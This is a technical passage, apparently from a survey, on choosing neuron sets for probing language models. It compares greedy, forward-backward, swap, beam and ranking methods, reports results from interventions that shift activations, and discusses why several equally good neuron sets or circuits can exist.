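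Zhang proves that FoBa finds exactly the right inputs with high probability if a few inputs generate the target, their coefficients are well above the noise, and no small set of inputs is close to redundant. No similar result is possible for forward selection, because forward steps can still add wrong inputs under these conditions. Features in a language model may well violate all three conditions.

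In simulations with 100 examples, 500 moderately correlated inputs and five true ones, FoBa selected an average of 0.76 wrong inputs out of five, forward selection 1.8 and the lasso 3.2. On Boston housing prices, with 50 training examples, FoBa always fitted the training data better than forward selection. It also predicted new prices better with two or three inputs, but its test error rose faster with more inputs, which Zhang attributes to overfitting from the wider search. In the logistic simulations of Elenberg and colleagues, with 600 examples and 50 relevant inputs out of 200, forward selection and FoBa were both slightly better than matching pursuit, with no reported difference between the two, so backward steps evidently don't always correct much.

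For classifiers, *Forward-Backward Greedy Algorithms for General Convex Smooth Functions over A Cardinality Constraint* (2014) extends FoBa to losses such as logistic loss. It also offers a version that chooses additions by slope, as matching pursuit does, which greatly reduces the computation in the forward steps. *Sparse Optimization on General Atomic Sets* (2019) analyses a related forward-backward method and obtains the same worst-case guarantee as plain greedy selection, so the benefit of backward steps has to be measured on the data at hand.

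### Swaps

A swap exchanges one neuron in the set for one outside it. Unlike floating search and FoBa, a search by swaps never needs to exceed the target size:

1. Start from any set of $k$ neurons, such as the result of forward selection.
2. For each neuron in the set and each one outside it, score the set with the two exchanged.
3. Make an exchange that improves the score, and return to step 2. Stop when none does.

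The pair $n_3$ and $n_1$ allows two possible swaps. Replacing $n_1$ with $n_2$ leaves $R^2$ at 0.75, and replacing $n_3$ with $n_2$ raises it to 1.00. A swap also corrects pruning's choice of a single neuron, because replacing $n_1$ with $n_3$ raises $R^2$ from 0.50 to 0.67. In this example, the two searches therefore agree at both sizes once swaps are allowed.

Hazimeh and Mazumder (2018), in *Fast Best Subset Selection*, showed how to test swaps in linear regression without refitting. They keep the other coefficients fixed and calculate the coefficient that the incoming input would get. If all inputs are on the same scale, the swap reduces the error exactly when this coefficient is larger in absolute value than that of the input it replaces. Their method also includes a penalty for each input, which cancels out because the size of the set doesn't change. In the probe on $n_3$ and $n_1$,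 the coefficients are 0.61 and 0.35. Neuron $n_2$ would get 0.71 in place of $n_3$, which reduces the error, but only 0.35 in place of $n_1$, which doesn't. Replacing $n_3$ with $n_2$ gives an $R^2$ of 0.875, and refitting both coefficients raises it to 1.00.

A set of 50 neurons from a layer of 768 has $50 \times 718 = 35{,}900$ possible swaps. If each swap needs a new probe, testing them all once takes almost as long as the entire forward search. With the coefficient test, each swap takes only a few arithmetic operations, and Hazimeh and Mazumder report that their algorithm usually finishes in fewer than 20 rounds. *L0Learn* (Hazimeh, 2022) describes their software, which handles classification as well as regression. The Gaussian probe of Torroba Hennigen and colleagues would also avoid retraining.

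When no single swap improves the set, a double swap still might. Suppose the case of Elenberg and colleagues with $z = 0.1$ had two independent decoys instead of one, each with an $R^2$ of 0.04. Forward selection would take both and reach 0.077. Swapping either decoy for one member of the perfect pair lowers the score to 0.049 or less, so the search stops there, although swapping both would raise it to 1.00. Hazimeh and Mazumder define larger swaps and show that the result is certain to be the best possible only when the swaps are large enough. For 50 neurons out of 768, there are about 315 million ways to swap two for two.

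### Beam search and restarts

Beam search avoids committing early to one set by keeping several at each step. With a width of $w$, it keeps the $w$ best single neurons, extends each of them with every other neuron, keeps the $w$ best pairs, and so on. A width of two is enough for the three neurons, because the search keeps $n_3$ and one of the tied neurons, say $n_1$, and finds the perfect pair when it extends $n_1$ with $n_2$. With the two decoys, a width of two fails because the decoys fill both places. A width of three also keeps the neuron that scores 0.01, and the search finds its partner in the next round.

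The computation grows in proportion to the number of sets kept at each step. Keeping ten sets while selecting 50 of 768 neurons takes up to about 365,000 fits. Much of this computation can be wasted, because the ten best sets may differ only in which near-copy of the same neuron they contain. A researcher could limit the waste by discarding any set whose predictions are almost identical to those of a set already kept.

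Restarting means running the search several times, each from a different first neuron. In the example, starting from $n_1$ or $n_2$ leads to a score of 1.00, and starting from $n_3$ leads to 0.75. Ten restarts take about as much computation as a beam of width ten, and trying every neuron in a BERT layer as the first of 50 selected neurons would take 28 million fits. Restarting with different samples of the training data also shows how often noise changes the selection. As with any search, the final score should come from separate test data.

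None of these methods is guaranteed to find the best set. Jain and Zongker cite a proof by Cover and Van Campenhout that a sequential search must examine every subset to guarantee this. Subsets can rank in any order by error rate, as long as adding an input never makes the best possible classifier worse, so the scores of the sets a search has tried may give no information about the best set if the search missed it.

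## Three neuron rankings tested on 156 morphology tasks

A search method can score well because it found good neurons or because its probe is good. Scoring each method with its own probe confuses the two causes. Antverg and Belinkov separated them by testing every neuron ranking with two kinds of probe. They also tested whether changing the top-ranked neurons changes the words a model predicts.

### Two probes for every ranking

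Each task was to predict a grammatical attribute of a word, such as tense or gender, from its activation vector in multilingual BERT. The study covered 13 attributes in nine languages, including Arabic, Finnish, Hindi and Turkish. There were 52 combinations of language and attribute, because not every language has every attribute. Testing each combination in layers 2, 7 and 12 gave 156 tasks.

Antverg and Belinkov compared three ways to rank the 768 neurons of a layer. The greedy ranking adds one neuron at a time by the log-likelihood of the Gaussian probe. The weight ranking trains one linear probe on the whole layer and sorts the neurons by the average size of their coefficients across labels. The mean-difference ranking uses no probe. It gives neuron $j$ the score

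$$s_j = \sum_{v,\,v'} \left|\mu_{v,j} - \mu_{v',j}\right|$$

where $\mu_{v,j}$ is the neuron's average activation on words with label $v$, and the sum runs over pairs of labels.

The comparison also included the reverse of each ranking, which starts with the neurons ranked worst, and one random order. A linear probe and a Gaussian probe each read the first $k$ neurons in all seven orderings, for $k$ up to 150.

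To see what this adds, write $A(P, R)$ for the accuracy of probe $P$ on the top neurons of ranking $R$. The usual comparison tests the Gaussian probe on the greedy ranking against the linear probe on the weight ranking. The crossed design splits that gap in two:

$$A(\text{Gauss}, \text{greedy}) - A(\text{linear}, \text{weight}) = \big[A(\text{Gauss}, \text{greedy}) - A(\text{linear}, \text{greedy})\big] + \big[A(\text{linear}, \text{greedy}) - A(\text{linear}, \text{weight})\big]$$

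The first bracket compares two probes on the same neurons, and the second compares two sets of neurons under the same probe. Suppose accuracy is 90 percent for the Gaussian probe on the greedy ranking, 84 percent for the linear probe on the weight ranking and 82 percent for the linear probe on the greedy ranking. The greedy method then leads by 6 points, but only because of its probe, which raises accuracy by 8 points, while its choice of neurons lowers accuracy by 2.

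One could also split the gap using the Gaussian probe on the weight ranking as the intermediate step. The result might differ, because a set of neurons can suit one probe better than another. Neither probe produced the mean-difference ranking, so it gives a fairer comparison of the probes.

### Random neurons that beat the best ones

With the probe held fixed, accuracy in most configurations was highest on the top-ranked neurons, lower on random neurons, and lowest on the bottom-ranked neurons, as expected. This was true of all three rankings and both probes.

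Comparisons across probes were much less consistent. In slightly more than half of the configurations, one probe reading random neurons, or even neurons from the bottom of a ranking, beat the other probe reading its own top neurons. Sometimes the Gaussian probe won this way once it had enough neurons. In other configurations, its accuracy soon stalled or fell, and the linear probe did better with neurons from the bottom of a ranking. Anyone who judged the rankings by these scores would conclude that random neurons were better than carefully selected ones.

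When both probes read the same neurons, the Gaussian probe was usually more accurate. The difference was statistically significant for six of the seven orderings with 10 neurons, and for five of the seven with 50 or 150. When each probe used its own ranking, the Gaussian probe was more accurate with 10 and 50 neurons, and the linear probe was more accurate with 150. These tests probably overstate the certainty somewhat, because they treat three layers of the same model, run on the same words, as separate observations.

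With small sets of neurons, the linear probe was more accurate using the greedy ranking than using the ranking from its own weights, but with larger sets its own ranking was better. The greedy search therefore finds better small sets, even for a probe that played no part in the search. The linear probe was usually least accurate with the mean-difference ranking.

### Selectivity and memorization

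A probe can also score well by learning which label goes with which word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this, using the same kind of control as Durrani and colleagues, with a random label for each distinct word. Selectivity is the difference between the probe's two accuracies:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the random labels}$$

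A linear probe using ELMo activations to predict English parts of speech scored 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on the random labels, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, for a selectivity of 4.5 points, because it was much better at memorizing words but only 0.1 points better at the task.

In every configuration, Antverg and Belinkov found that the Gaussian probe was less selective than the linear probe beyond a certain number of neurons, whichever neuron ranking they used. They conclude that the Gaussian probe tends to memorize words. It has more capacity to do so because, with 50 neurons, it fits 1,325 parameters per label, compared with 51 for the linear probe. The part-of-speech results also fit this explanation. Most part-of-speech configurations were among those where the Gaussian probe won with random or reversed neurons,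 and parts of speech such as pronouns and determiners are short, closed lists of words that are worth memorizing.

However, low selectivity is weaker evidence than it looks, because activations that make a word easy to identify help any probe with the random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on those labels. It tested a method that prompts a language model to do the probing task. The method reached 74.5 percent on random part-of-speech labels, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another experiment in the same paper suggested the opposite.

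That objection matters less in the crossed design, because both probes read the same neurons and had the same information about word identity. The gap in selectivity must come from how they use it. But a flexible probe may be better at both memorizing and extracting real grammatical information, so its lower selectivity doesn't show how much of its higher accuracy comes from memorization. Selectivity also falls when accuracy on the real task falls, so in the configurations where the Gaussian probe did badly, it could have had low selectivity without memorizing more than the linear probe.

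Researchers still use control tasks, and some adapt them to the cues a probe might exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes activations from different positions in a model's written reasoning. Position itself helps predict the label, and a control for word identity would not account for this. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels only among activations from the same position. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.28 AUC in one model and 0.26 in another.

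### Why the greedy ranking loses on larger sets

Antverg and Belinkov suggest that the greedy ranking declines because greediness matters more as the sets grow and because the Gaussian assumption can hide informative neurons.

Their design cannot separate these explanations, because the study's only greedy search was also its only search with a Gaussian probe. Reading the finished ranking with a different probe doesn't help, because the same search still produced that ranking.

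Other evidence gives somewhat more support to the Gaussian explanation. Stańczak and colleagues scored probes on random sets of BERT neurons, which rules out any effect of greedy selection. The Gaussian probe's average normalized mutual information was −0.15 with 10 neurons, −1.20 with 50 and −3.97 with 100. The better version of their shared linear probe scored 0.04, 0.18 and 0.31. The Gaussian scores vary a lot around these averages, and a few very bad cases probably account for much of the decline. Still, scores this poor would make it hard to rank the later candidates in a search.

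The search may make this worse by continuing after every remaining candidate lowers the validation score. From then on, it picks the neuron that harms the Gaussian probe least. That could easily be a neuron with few outliers and little information, which would then rank above a more informative neuron with outliers.

Stańczak and colleagues also ran the greedy search with their shared linear probes, which did much better than the Gaussian probe as the sets grew. This suggests that greedy search can work well on larger sets with a different probe. But the same probe both chose and scored the neurons, so the comparison has the problem the crossed design was meant to solve.

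Greediness also doesn't fully explain why greedy selection does worse than the weight ranking. It explains why greedy selection misses the best set, but the weight ranking is only an approximation too. The weight ranking may improve as the set grows. Its coefficients come from a probe that reads all 768 neurons, so they should be a better guide to a set of 150 than to a set of ten, which leaves out most of the neurons that shaped them.

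Two further searches could show whether the Gaussian assumption or the greedy search is the main cause. One would keep the greedy procedure but replace the Gaussian probe with a linear probe retrained for every candidate. Choosing 150 neurons this way takes 104,025 fits, or about 29 hours per configuration at one second each, which is feasible for a few configurations. The other would keep the Gaussian probe and improve the search by swapping selected neurons for unselected ones, which needs no retraining. If the linear probe did much better with the neurons from the first search and no better with those from the second, the Gaussian assumption would be the main cause.

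### Changing the neurons and watching the model

Even a perfect probe shows only that a classifier can extract information from the activations, not that the model uses it to make predictions. Antverg and Belinkov tested whether the model uses it by changing a word's activations at the top-ranked neurons and letting the remaining layers predict the word from the altered activations. This test uses no probe after the neurons are ranked.

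They first set the selected neurons to zero, which had surprisingly little effect. In most configurations, they could zero about 400 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without causing more errors. Zeroing 600 or 700 mostly made the model predict meaningless punctuation. The order in which they zeroed the neurons made no clear difference, and in some configurations starting from the bottom of a ranking worked better.

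They then tried shifting the neurons toward another label. To change a word from label $v$ to label $v'$, they replaced the activation of each selected neuron by

$$a_j' = a_j + \alpha_j \left(\mu_{v',j} - \mu_{v,j}\right)$$

The coefficient $\alpha_j$ decreases from 8 for the first neuron in the ranking to 0 for the last. A coefficient of 1 would move an average past-tense verb to the present-tense mean. If a neuron averages 1 on past-tense verbs and −1 on present-tense verbs, a coefficient of 8 changes an activation of 1 to −15, far beyond the present-tense mean. Antverg and Belinkov chose 8 using separate development data because smaller values changed too few words and larger ones caused too many other errors.

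A change counts as a success if the predicted word keeps its lemma, or dictionary form, but has a different value of the attribute. When the aim is to change tense, turning "makes" into "made" is a success, but turning it into "make" or "prepared" is not. Software identified the lemmas and attributes, which limited this test to English, Spanish and French.

Shifting was far more effective than zeroing. For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting the top 50 neurons of the mean-difference ranking succeeded on 37 percent of words, with 49 percent of predictions wrong in some way. Zeroing the same neurons never succeeded and caused errors on 1 percent. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) similarly found that replacing one value of a property with another is more complete and reliable than removing the property. Zeroing may be less effective partly because it gives the model no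 evidence for the opposite label. The word was also still in the input, so many other neurons continued to indicate the original form.

The table shows the success rate at the point where adding more neurons stopped helping, with the number of neurons in brackets.

| Attribute and layer | Weight ranking | Greedy ranking | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense, 2 | 39% (60) | 26% (150) | 38% (30) |
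| English tense, 7 | 37% (50) | 34% (70) | 34% (30) |
| English tense, 12 | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish number, 2 | 28% (110) | 19% (100) | 35% (60) |
| Spanish number, 7 | 26% (50) | 20% (40) | 25% (30) |
| Spanish number, 12 | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender, 2 | 29% (50) | 25% (80) | 37% (50) |
| Spanish gender, 7 | 29% (50) | 31% (50) | 33% (30) |
| Spanish gender, 12 | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |

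For English tense in layer 2, the greedy ranking needed 150 neurons to reach a success rate of 26 percent, while the mean-difference ranking reached 38 percent with 30. Across all 24 configurations in the three languages, the mean-difference ranking had the highest success rate in 19 and the weight ranking in five. The greedy ranking was never the best, although the small sets of neurons it selected had worked best for the linear probe.

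Antverg and Belinkov take this as further evidence that the Gaussian method's high probing accuracy came from its classifier, especially from memorization, rather than from its neurons. But the Gaussian probe's memorization can't directly explain why the greedy ranking also helped the linear probe on small sets of neurons. Neurons that are useful for prediction can still be a poor choice for changing the model.

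### Why a good set for a probe may be a poor handle

A greedy search leaves near-copies of its chosen neurons until late, but the rest of the model may read all the copies.

Suppose the later layers compute tense from the average of five nearly identical neurons, each equal to 1 for past and −1 for present. A probe needs only one of them, but changing that one from 1 to −1 lowers the average only to 0.6, so the model still treats the verb as past tense. Changing all five lowers it to −1. A mean-difference ranking would put the five neurons next to each other because their scores are nearly equal, which is useful here even though such redundancy is a weakness in a small probe.

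In the example, a coefficient of 8 could make up for this, since moving one copy to −15 lowers the average to −2.2. A real network is nonlinear and may not respond in proportion to such an extreme value. Redundancy would explain why the greedy ranking needed so many neurons for English tense, but Antverg and Belinkov did not test this explanation. A test could add the closest copies of each greedily selected neuron and repeat the shift.

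The shift may also favour the mean-difference ranking by design. It moves each neuron in proportion to the difference between two class means, which is what that ranking sorts by. For an attribute with two labels, the squared length of the whole shift is

$$\sum_{j \in C} \alpha_j^2 \left(\mu_{v',j} - \mu_{v,j}\right)^2$$

The mean-difference ranking selects the neurons whose means differ most between the two labels and gives the largest coefficients to those with the largest differences, so no other ranking can move the activation vector further with the same number of neurons. The reversed ranking selects the neurons with the smallest differences, so moving them would do little even if the model used them. A neuron that a greedy search selected only to cancel noise, with equal means on both labels, doesn't move at all.

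The mean-difference ranking also caused more errors of every kind, including many that changed the word itself, as one would expect from a larger disturbance. A fairer test would scale the shifts to the same length for every ranking, or copy the selected activations from the same sentence with the verb in the other tense.

The length of the shift can't explain every result. In XLM-R, another multilingual model, the mean-difference ranking came first alone in only 11 of the 24 configurations and the weight ranking in eight, with ties for first in the rest. For English tense in layer 7, the weight ranking succeeded on 34 percent of words and the mean-difference ranking on only 9 percent, even though the mean-difference ranking produced the longer shift. The greedy ranking was last in all 24 configurations, so its poor result doesn't depend only on the comparison with the mean-difference ranking.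 However, the weight ranking may also select neurons with larger mean differences than the greedy ranking does.

Antverg, Ben-David and Belinkov (2022) later used the same kind of shift in *IDANI* to improve classifiers trained on one kind of text, such as airline reviews, when applied to another, such as film reviews. They shifted the activations of the second kind toward those of the first. With the best settings for each of 52 pairs of text types, the mean-difference ranking beat the weight ranking in 47 pairs. The average gain was 1.77 points for the mean-difference ranking and 0.93 for the weight ranking, but choosing those settings required the test labels. With a fixed 50 neurons and a top coefficient of 8, the average gain was 0.25 points for both rankings.

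Mean differences aren't always the best way to change a model's behavior. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) shifted whole activation vectors in Llama 3.1 8B to change which of two conflicting instructions the model followed. On the paper's main measure of success, which excludes broken text, a direction built from logistic probes reached 0.530 and a mean-difference direction only 0.156.

The information a model encodes is sometimes also information it uses. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) measured how well a probe could read a speaker's characteristics from each layer of speech-recognition models, and how much shifting that layer's activations improved transcription. The correlation between the two was 0.004 for sex or gender in Whisper but 0.64 for age in HuBERT. In the HuBERT case, the best layers for probing and shifting were next to each other.

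## How far the neuron sets of different methods overlap

Counting the neurons that two methods both select is a simpler way to compare neuron rankings than probing or changing the neurons. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues did this in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* and found that the greedy Gaussian search overlapped least with the other methods. They hypothesize that neurons found by several methods are more informative, so they think the Gaussian ranking needs further investigation. But a good greedy search could also have low overlap, because a layer with many redundant neurons contains many different sets that predict equally well.

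### Six methods and two agreement scores

Fan and colleagues ranked the 768 neurons in each of layers 1, 6 and 12 of BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R, separately for each of 20 parts of speech. They compared the top 10, 30 and 50 neurons from six methods. Two are filters, one of which ranks neurons by mean difference and the other by how closely the words that activate a neuron above a threshold match the words with the tag. Three rank neurons by their coefficients in a linear probe, with a penalty on absolute coefficients (lasso), squared coefficients (ridge) or both (elastic net). The sixth is the greedy Gaussian search of Torroba Hennigen and colleagues.

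If $S_m$ is the set of neurons that method $m$ selects and $M$ is the number of methods, the first score is the average overlap with the other methods:

$$o(m, m') = \frac{|S_m \cap S_{m'}|}{|S_m \cup S_{m'}|}, \qquad \text{AvgOverlap}(m) = \frac{1}{M-1} \sum_{m' \neq m} o(m, m')$$

The second score, NeuronVote, also accounts for the order of the neurons. Neurons get points for each of the other methods that selected them, with the most points going to a method's top-ranked neuron. The neurons with the highest totals form a consensus set, and NeuronVote is the overlap between that set and $S_m$. The table gives the averages for BERT.

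| Method | Average overlap | NeuronVote |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.269 | 0.532 |
| Elastic net | 0.258 | 0.514 |
| Lasso | 0.240 | 0.473 |
| Ridge | 0.177 | 0.362 |
| Threshold filter | 0.156 | 0.365 |
| Greedy Gaussian | 0.086 | 0.169 |
| Random neurons | 0.021 | 0.021 |

Two random sets of $k$ neurons from a layer of $d$ have an overlap of about $k/(2d-k)$. Averaged over sets of 10, 30 and 50, this is 0.020, so the random baseline is at chance. Two sets of 50 share about 21 neurons at an overlap of 0.269 and about 8 at 0.086, compared with 3 by chance. The Gaussian search also had the lowest NeuronVote of the six methods in every layer of all three models.

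Some pairs agreed much more than these averages suggest. Mean difference and elastic net matched on up to 66 percent of their top neurons, elastic net and lasso on up to 64 percent, and mean difference and lasso on 55 percent. For pairs, Fan and colleagues count the shared neurons without dividing by the union, so the 66 percent probably means 33 neurons out of 50, which would be an overlap of 0.49. The claim in their abstract that ranking methods share over 60 percent of their rankings describes only the closest pairs. Ridge matched no other method on more than 29 percent, and the two filters matched each other on at most 30 percent.

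Mean difference and the penalized probes may agree partly because of how the methods work. If a logistic probe starts training with all its coefficients at zero, its first step ranks neurons by mean difference, as in matching pursuit. A strong penalty or a short training run can keep the coefficients close to that ranking. Both methods also favour neurons with large activations unless all neurons are on a common scale, whereas rescaling a neuron has little effect on the Gaussian search.

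One experiment by Fan and colleagues suggests that the scale of neurons' activations affects how much the methods agree. They tried a new filter that divides the mean difference by the neuron's range of activations on words with the tag. This filter had a lower NeuronVote than the plain mean difference in every layer of every model, and in XLM-R's last layer it scored 0.253, compared with 0.497 for the plain mean difference. The other methods may therefore agree partly because they select neurons with large activations.

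### Low agreement and poor neurons

In the same study, closer agreement with other methods did not always mean higher accuracy. A linear classifier trained on ridge's top 30 neurons was 95 percent accurate, compared with 93 percent for lasso, 92 for mean difference and 81 for random neurons. Ridge stayed ahead with up to 100 neurons, although it agreed with the other methods much less than lasso and mean difference did. Fan and colleagues distrust classifier accuracy as a measure because it favours methods that resemble the classifier, but that can't easily explain ridge's lead over lasso, which also uses a linear probe.

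This test did not include the Gaussian search. Antverg and Belinkov found that a linear probe performed better on small sets of neurons selected by the Gaussian search than on those selected by the probe's own weights, but the Gaussian search's neurons were the least effective for changing a model's predictions.

Scoring neuron sets by their agreement with other methods' sets can give the best set the lowest score. Suppose a layer has 16 neurons, and the target is the sum of four independent signals that account for 28, 26, 24 and 22 percent of its variance. Each signal appears in four near-copies. A filter that selects four neurons takes all four copies of the strongest signal and explains 28 percent of the variance. Forward selection takes one copy of each signal and explains almost all of the variance. The two sets share one of their seven distinct neurons, an overlap of 0.14. If three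 filters that all chose the first set were compared with forward selection, each filter's average overlap with the other three methods would be 0.71, and forward selection's would be 0.14.

Forward selection would also choose different neurons on a new sample of data, because which copy of each signal it took would depend on noise. Two runs would share only one neuron on average. If every signal has $m$ interchangeable neurons, two equally good sets have a Jaccard overlap of about $1/(2m-1)$. The filter would return the same four neurons each time and look much more reliable.

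The scores also depend on which methods are compared. Suppose three of the six methods overlap with each other by 0.5, and all other pairs overlap by 0.1. Those three would average 0.26, much like the top three in BERT, and the rest would average 0.10. Suppose the comparison then gains two more greedy methods that overlap by 0.5 with each other and with the Gaussian search, with the other pairs still at 0.1. The neurons each original method selects would not have changed, but all three greedy methods would now average 0.21, the same as the original leading group.

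Fan and colleagues concede that consensus can mislead, because a method that selects different neurons gets a low score if most of the other methods form a "lobby". They hope to reduce the problem by including many theoretically different methods, and they think a method is unlikely in practice to find an entirely different set. However, their comparison included only one greedy search.

That search was also the only method to use a Gaussian probe, so this comparison again can't separate the effect of greediness from that of the Gaussian assumption. Poor covariance estimates are one possible cause of the low agreement, and they should matter less for labels with many examples. On three very common semantic tags, the Gaussian search's NeuronVote in BERT was 0.222 to 0.257, compared with 0.147 to 0.183 for parts of speech. But on ten phrase labels, four of which are as common as those tags,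 it was only 0.122 to 0.181.

Greedy selection with the shared linear probe of Stańczak and colleagues would be a better test. If the neurons it selected overlapped with the elastic net's as little as the Gaussian search's do, greedy selection would be the more likely cause of the low overlap.

### Redundancy in BERT and XLNet

The 16-neuron example matters only if real layers contain many neurons that can replace each other. Dalvi and colleagues could drop 85 percent of the neurons in BERT and 92 percent in XLNet by keeping one at random from each correlated group. The groups in BERT had 6.7 members on average. If the members of a group were interchangeable, two good sets would overlap by about 0.08, close to the Gaussian search's 0.086. The match is only suggestive, because many neurons in a group correlate too weakly to replace each other.

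The choice within each group was random, so many other choices would presumably have worked as well. Even if only 100 groups each contained two interchangeable neurons, there would be $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, equally good sets.

Whole layers can also replace each other. On core linguistic tasks such as part-of-speech tagging, up to 11 of BERT's 13 layers were each enough for a classifier to perform within 1 percent of one that read all 13. Layers share no neurons, so a task can have as many as 11 separate sets of 768 neurons that work almost equally well. The much smaller sets that a sparse probe reads may be harder to replace.

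Dalvi and colleagues also looked for the smallest set of top-ranked neurons that kept at least 97 percent of the full classifier's performance. In BERT, this set had 290 of the 9,984 neurons for part-of-speech tagging and 750 for chunking. After further training on sentence-level tasks, 30 neurons were enough for sentiment and 10 for recognizing duplicate questions.

The paper describes at least 92 percent of neurons as redundant for any one task. A classifier that has the selected neurons doesn't need the redundant ones, but those may still carry information about the task. Dalvi and colleagues say they wanted only one minimal set because trying every combination is infeasible. The remaining neurons may well contain other such sets, as Durrani and colleagues' results for BERT's lowest-ranked neurons suggest.

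Redundancy may also explain why agreement falls in the last layer. The elastic net's NeuronVote fell from 0.544 at layer 6 to 0.391 at layer 12 in BERT, and from 0.531 to 0.373 in XLM-R. Fan and colleagues suggest that the last layers of RoBERTa and XLM-R contain highly correlated neurons. The elastic net's choice among such neurons may be largely arbitrary.

### Equally good sets in statistics

Cancer researchers had the same problem with genes. Different methods, or different samples of patients, produced different lists of genes that all seemed to predict equally well. Statnikov and Aliferis (2010) showed in *Analysis and Computational Dissection of Molecular Signature Multiplicity* that this can happen even with unlimited data, though many had blamed small samples.

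In *Algorithms for Discovery of Multiple Markov Boundaries*, Statnikov, Lytkin and colleagues (2013) looked for Markov boundaries, which are sets of variables that predict the label as well as possible and contain nothing unnecessary. Once the values in such a set are known, no other variable adds information about the label, and no smaller set inside it has this property. They note that some distributions have exactly one Markov boundary, but others may have several.

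Two neurons can be equally useful to a probe without being near-copies of each other. Suppose two neurons always have the same sign, the label depends only on that sign, and the sizes of their activations vary independently. If each neuron's activation is Gaussian, the correlation between them is only 0.64, but either one gives a probe as much information about the label as both together. A method that identifies substitutes by correlation alone could miss this pair.

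Statnikov and Aliferis used simulated data that closely imitated real gene measurements to test how many of the equally predictive gene sets result from small samples. The number of sets fell as the sample grew, but with 4,500 or more samples it stayed between 160 and 644. Between 53 and 279 of these contained none of the other sets. So small samples produced some of the alternative sets, and the rest came from relationships between the genes.

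Exact ties are less likely among neurons, since each near-copy usually has some noise of its own. Reading several copies averages out that noise, so a larger probe might gain slightly from using all of them. But when a probe is limited to a few neurons and tested on a few thousand examples, the results often don't show which of several almost equally good sets is best.

Borboudakis and Tsamardinos (2021), in *Extending greedy feature selection algorithms to multiple solutions*, name four roles a variable can have. An indispensable variable belongs to every best set, and a replaceable one belongs to some but not all. A redundant variable is informative in some context but belongs to no best set, and an irrelevant one is never informative. In the three-neuron example of forward selection and pruning, $n_1$ and $n_2$ are indispensable and $n_3$ is redundant, even though $n_3$ is the best single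 neuron. Two exact copies of a French neuron would each be replaceable.

Borboudakis and Tsamardinos also argue that returning different sets on different samples isn't a fault in an algorithm if several sets are tied for best, because even an ideal method would look unstable if it could return only one of them. Their method extends greedy forward-backward selection to return many equivalent sets.

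### Alternative neurons and circuits in language models

Recent studies that look for the parts of a network that perform a task, rather than the neurons a probe can read, have also found more than one answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough to test every candidate. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed whether exactly one of two inputs was on. Many different parts of this network reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and the same algorithm matched several different groups of neurons. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could accept several explanations, if each one predicts or controls the network well, or adopt stricter criteria.

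*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested all 4,096 subsets of selected groups of 12 neurons in language models. The models answered two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. Copying in the neurons' activations from a question about the first step alone often changed the answer from Scar to Simba. Two subsets with no neuron in common could each produce such a change for 3 of 10 questions in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B, counting only questions where the full group changed the answer.

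Separate subsets were common when the model only slightly preferred the right answer (13 of 15 questions) and less common when the preference was strong (4 of 13). The study is small, and Yavuz chose the cutoff between slight and strong preference after seeing some of the data. Still, it is plausible that more sets succeed when success is easier. A probing study that accepts any set within 5 points of the best score will likewise find more alternatives than one that accepts only sets within 1 point.

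Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, studied connections between components of GPT-2 instead of neurons. The task was to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. They found a set of connections that did this perfectly, then searched again with a penalty for reusing those connections and found a second set that also did it perfectly. The sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared 96, which is 4.1 percent of all the distinct connections in the two sets. Chance would give about 2 percent.

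The sets found by twenty such searches had only 11 connections in common, but those 11 alone were enough to do the task with over 90 percent accuracy. A small overlap can therefore contain the most important part of each set, and counting shared members doesn't show this.

Chen and colleagues also observed path dependence directly in ACDC, a method that considers connections one at a time and prunes those that seem unimportant. They shuffled the arbitrary order of the attention heads within a layer and left the pruning threshold unchanged. The runs kept about 353 connections on average, but only 174 were common to all of them.

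Overlap also depended on the target of the search. With another pruning method, the lowest overlap between runs was 0.34 when the pruned network had to reproduce all of the model's output probabilities, and 0.064 when it only had to do the task. A probe's label is a similarly narrow target, so many different sets of neurons may satisfy it.

### Reporting a selected set

A list of neurons with one score doesn't show whether other neurons would have done as well. To find out, a researcher can swap selected neurons for unselected ones, one at a time, and record the swaps that lower the score by no more than a chosen tolerance. For 8 neurons out of 1,024 candidates, testing every such swap takes 8,128 fits, about as many as one forward search.

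The tolerance should allow for chance differences in accuracy. Suppose two probes are equally good, and exactly one of them is right on a share $q$ of $n$ examples. The standard error of the difference in their accuracy is then about $\sqrt{q/n}$. With 2,000 examples and $q = 0.04$, this is 0.45 percentage points, so a difference of less than about 0.9 points (two standard errors) could easily be due to chance.

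Single swaps find only sets that closely resemble the original. *Finding Optimal Diverse Feature Sets with Alternative Feature Selection* (2023) looks for the best alternative that satisfies explicit constraints. For example, a researcher could require the new set to share at most half its neurons with the first. The penalty on reused connections in the GPT-2 study serves the same purpose.

The accuracy a new search reaches without the selected neurons is also useful. It depends on whether the researcher excludes them together or one at a time. Suppose neurons A and B carry copies of one signal, neuron C carries another, and each signal accounts for half of the target.

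| Neurons excluded | Best remaining set of up to two | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | A and C | 1.00 |
| A | B and C | 1.00 |
| C | A or B | 0.50 |
| A and C | B | 0.50 |

Excluding A and C together halves the score and makes the pair look unique. Excluding them one at a time shows that only A is replaceable. Statnikov and Aliferis saw the same failure in simulated data with 72 best sets. Repeatedly removing every selected variable and searching again found only one set, because all 72 shared a variable. Their own algorithm found all of them by excluding different subsets of the variables it had already selected.

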